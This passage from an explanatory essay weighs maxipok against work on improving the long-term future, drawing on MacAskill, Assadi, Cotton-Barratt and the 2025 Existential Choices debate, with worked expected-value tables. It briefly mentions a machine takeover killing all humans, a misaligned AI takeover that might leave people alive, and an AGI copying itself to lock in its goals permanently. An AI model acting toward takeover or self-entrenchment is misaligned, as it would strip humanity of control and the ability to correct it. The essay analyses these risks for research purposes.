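A different argument for maxipok is that if the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade in time, only a catastrophe can affect the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support preventing only the end of the civilisation that humans began. A machine takeover that killed every human would not end that civilisation if the machines carried it on, so the argument would not support preventing it. Maxipok is broader, since it also covers preventing permanent tyranny.

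MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that everything else would fade. An artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with at least the full range of human abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original to confirm that its goals had not changed. If space is easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first settles a star system might keep it for good. A dictator with ten secure years could use them to gain twenty more, and then use AI developed in that time to stay in power forever. They think that some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

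The historical evidence for permanent trajectory changes is weaker. *Past and future trajectory changes* looks for past changes that lasted, could have been avoided and mattered morally. Its main example is the Indian caste system, where genetic evidence shows that some groups have rarely married outsiders for thousands of years. This shows that social arrangements can outlast empires, but not that they can last as long as the Earth is habitable. Even 3,000 years is only three millionths of the billion years that may remain. The case for permanent trajectory changes therefore depends mostly on what future technology will make possible.

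### A rule of thumb cannot be false

Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the expected-value definition with Ord, argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that calling maxipok false is a kind of category mistake, since no rule of thumb gives the right answer every time. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically adopt, so one failure, such as the world government case, is not enough to discard it. He wants practical guidance for finding something better, and thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives without showing that people who pursued them would do more good.

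He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. It says that most things that could be locked in and take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

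The weaker claim would preserve much of maxipok's usefulness. If nine lock-ins in ten are disastrous, a person who opposes only the disastrous ones will be right about most lock-ins. But if the remaining tenth are much easier to influence, most of the good that people could do might still come from influencing those. Cotton-Barratt says he finds the weaker claim intuitively appealing, and neither side has good data on how bad lock-ins are likely to be.

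A simple rule can also help people cooperate. Another reader observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

### Surviving and flourishing

A model from the previous year expresses the graded view in two numbers. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one, as a percentage of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then

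Surviving × Flourishing

In his main example, Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent, so the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all the risk, because 0.80 × 12.5 is also 10.

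| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.47 |

The last row, added to MacAskill's examples, shows where the argument fails. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever its percentage is lower than that of Surviving. MacAskill (2025) accepts in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of the series, that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If Flourishing is 10 per cent, survival is the larger problem only if catastrophe is more than 90 per cent likely.

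The ratio of 36 depends on measuring from the best feasible future, which MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It compares the sizes of the two problems, not how much of either anyone can solve. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent would gain 0.1 points, and raising Flourishing from 10 to 10.125 per cent would gain the same. But that rise would require a lasting improvement across the whole future, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of achieving one the strongest objection to his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

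MacAskill also expects society to neglect Flourishing more than survival, because people do not want to die. He estimates that Americans would be willing to pay more than a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so existential risk could stay high only if society failed badly to act rationally. In the comments on his summary, Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal for anything that requires foresight. If Shah is right, work on survival could remain neglected even though people strongly want to live.

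A world that only just escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. This further weakens the case for prioritising survival. If such worlds in the example would achieve 5 per cent of the best feasible value instead of 10, raising Surviving from 80 to 90 per cent would gain 0.5 points instead of 1.

### The Existential Choices debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed that, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) defines "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including any AI systems that mattered morally. The debate treated permanent tyranny and other catastrophes with survivors as questions about the value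 of the future.

The debate therefore drew the line in a different place from maxipok. Someone working to prevent a permanent dictatorship is following maxipok, but the debate counted that work as improving the future. Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the announcement, thought there was only about a one in three chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill nearly all humans. His vote depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction.

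Several users objected to treating the two aims as alternatives. Dan Keys compared them with avoiding a serious car crash, which is worth doing both because you might die and because you might survive with terrible injuries. A voter in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* wrote that much of the work people do affects both. Jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubted that the debate was useful, since few projects differ predictably in which aim they serve. The objection is strong for work on AI takeover, which could end humanity or leave it powerless. It is weaker for work on asteroid defence or the legal rights of digital minds, each of which mostly serves one aim.

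### Catastrophe as a threshold on a scale

If surviving futures vary continuously in value, an existential catastrophe is an event whose loss exceeds a chosen threshold. Greaves's inequality already has this form, since she leaves the "large fraction" α vague. Suppose the future is worth 100, a loss must exceed 50 to count as an existential catastrophe, and at most one of the following events will happen.

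| Event | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 per cent | 100 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Permanent tyranny | 1 per cent | 51 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Badly divided space resources | 10 per cent | 49 | 4.90 | No |
| Slightly authoritarian world government | 50 per cent | 5 | 2.50 | No |

The total expected loss is 8.91, and the two existential catastrophes account for only 1.51 of it, or about 17 per cent. Someone who followed maxipok would ignore the rest. Lowering the threshold to 45 would raise the existential risk from 2 to 12 per cent without any change in the world. On a graded view, a published figure for existential risk therefore means little without a threshold and some indication of how much lies just below it.

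MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people concerned with the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Each event in the table would qualify if people could prevent it. This definition also sets a threshold, but on how much the decisions could change expected value, so a likely event with a modest loss can pass it, while a very small improvement in the odds of extinction might not.

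A threshold can still help in choosing what to study first, as long as nobody treats a loss of 51 as different in kind from a loss of 49. Of the four events, only extinction counts as a catastrophe at every threshold below 100, because it removes the whole of a valuable future.
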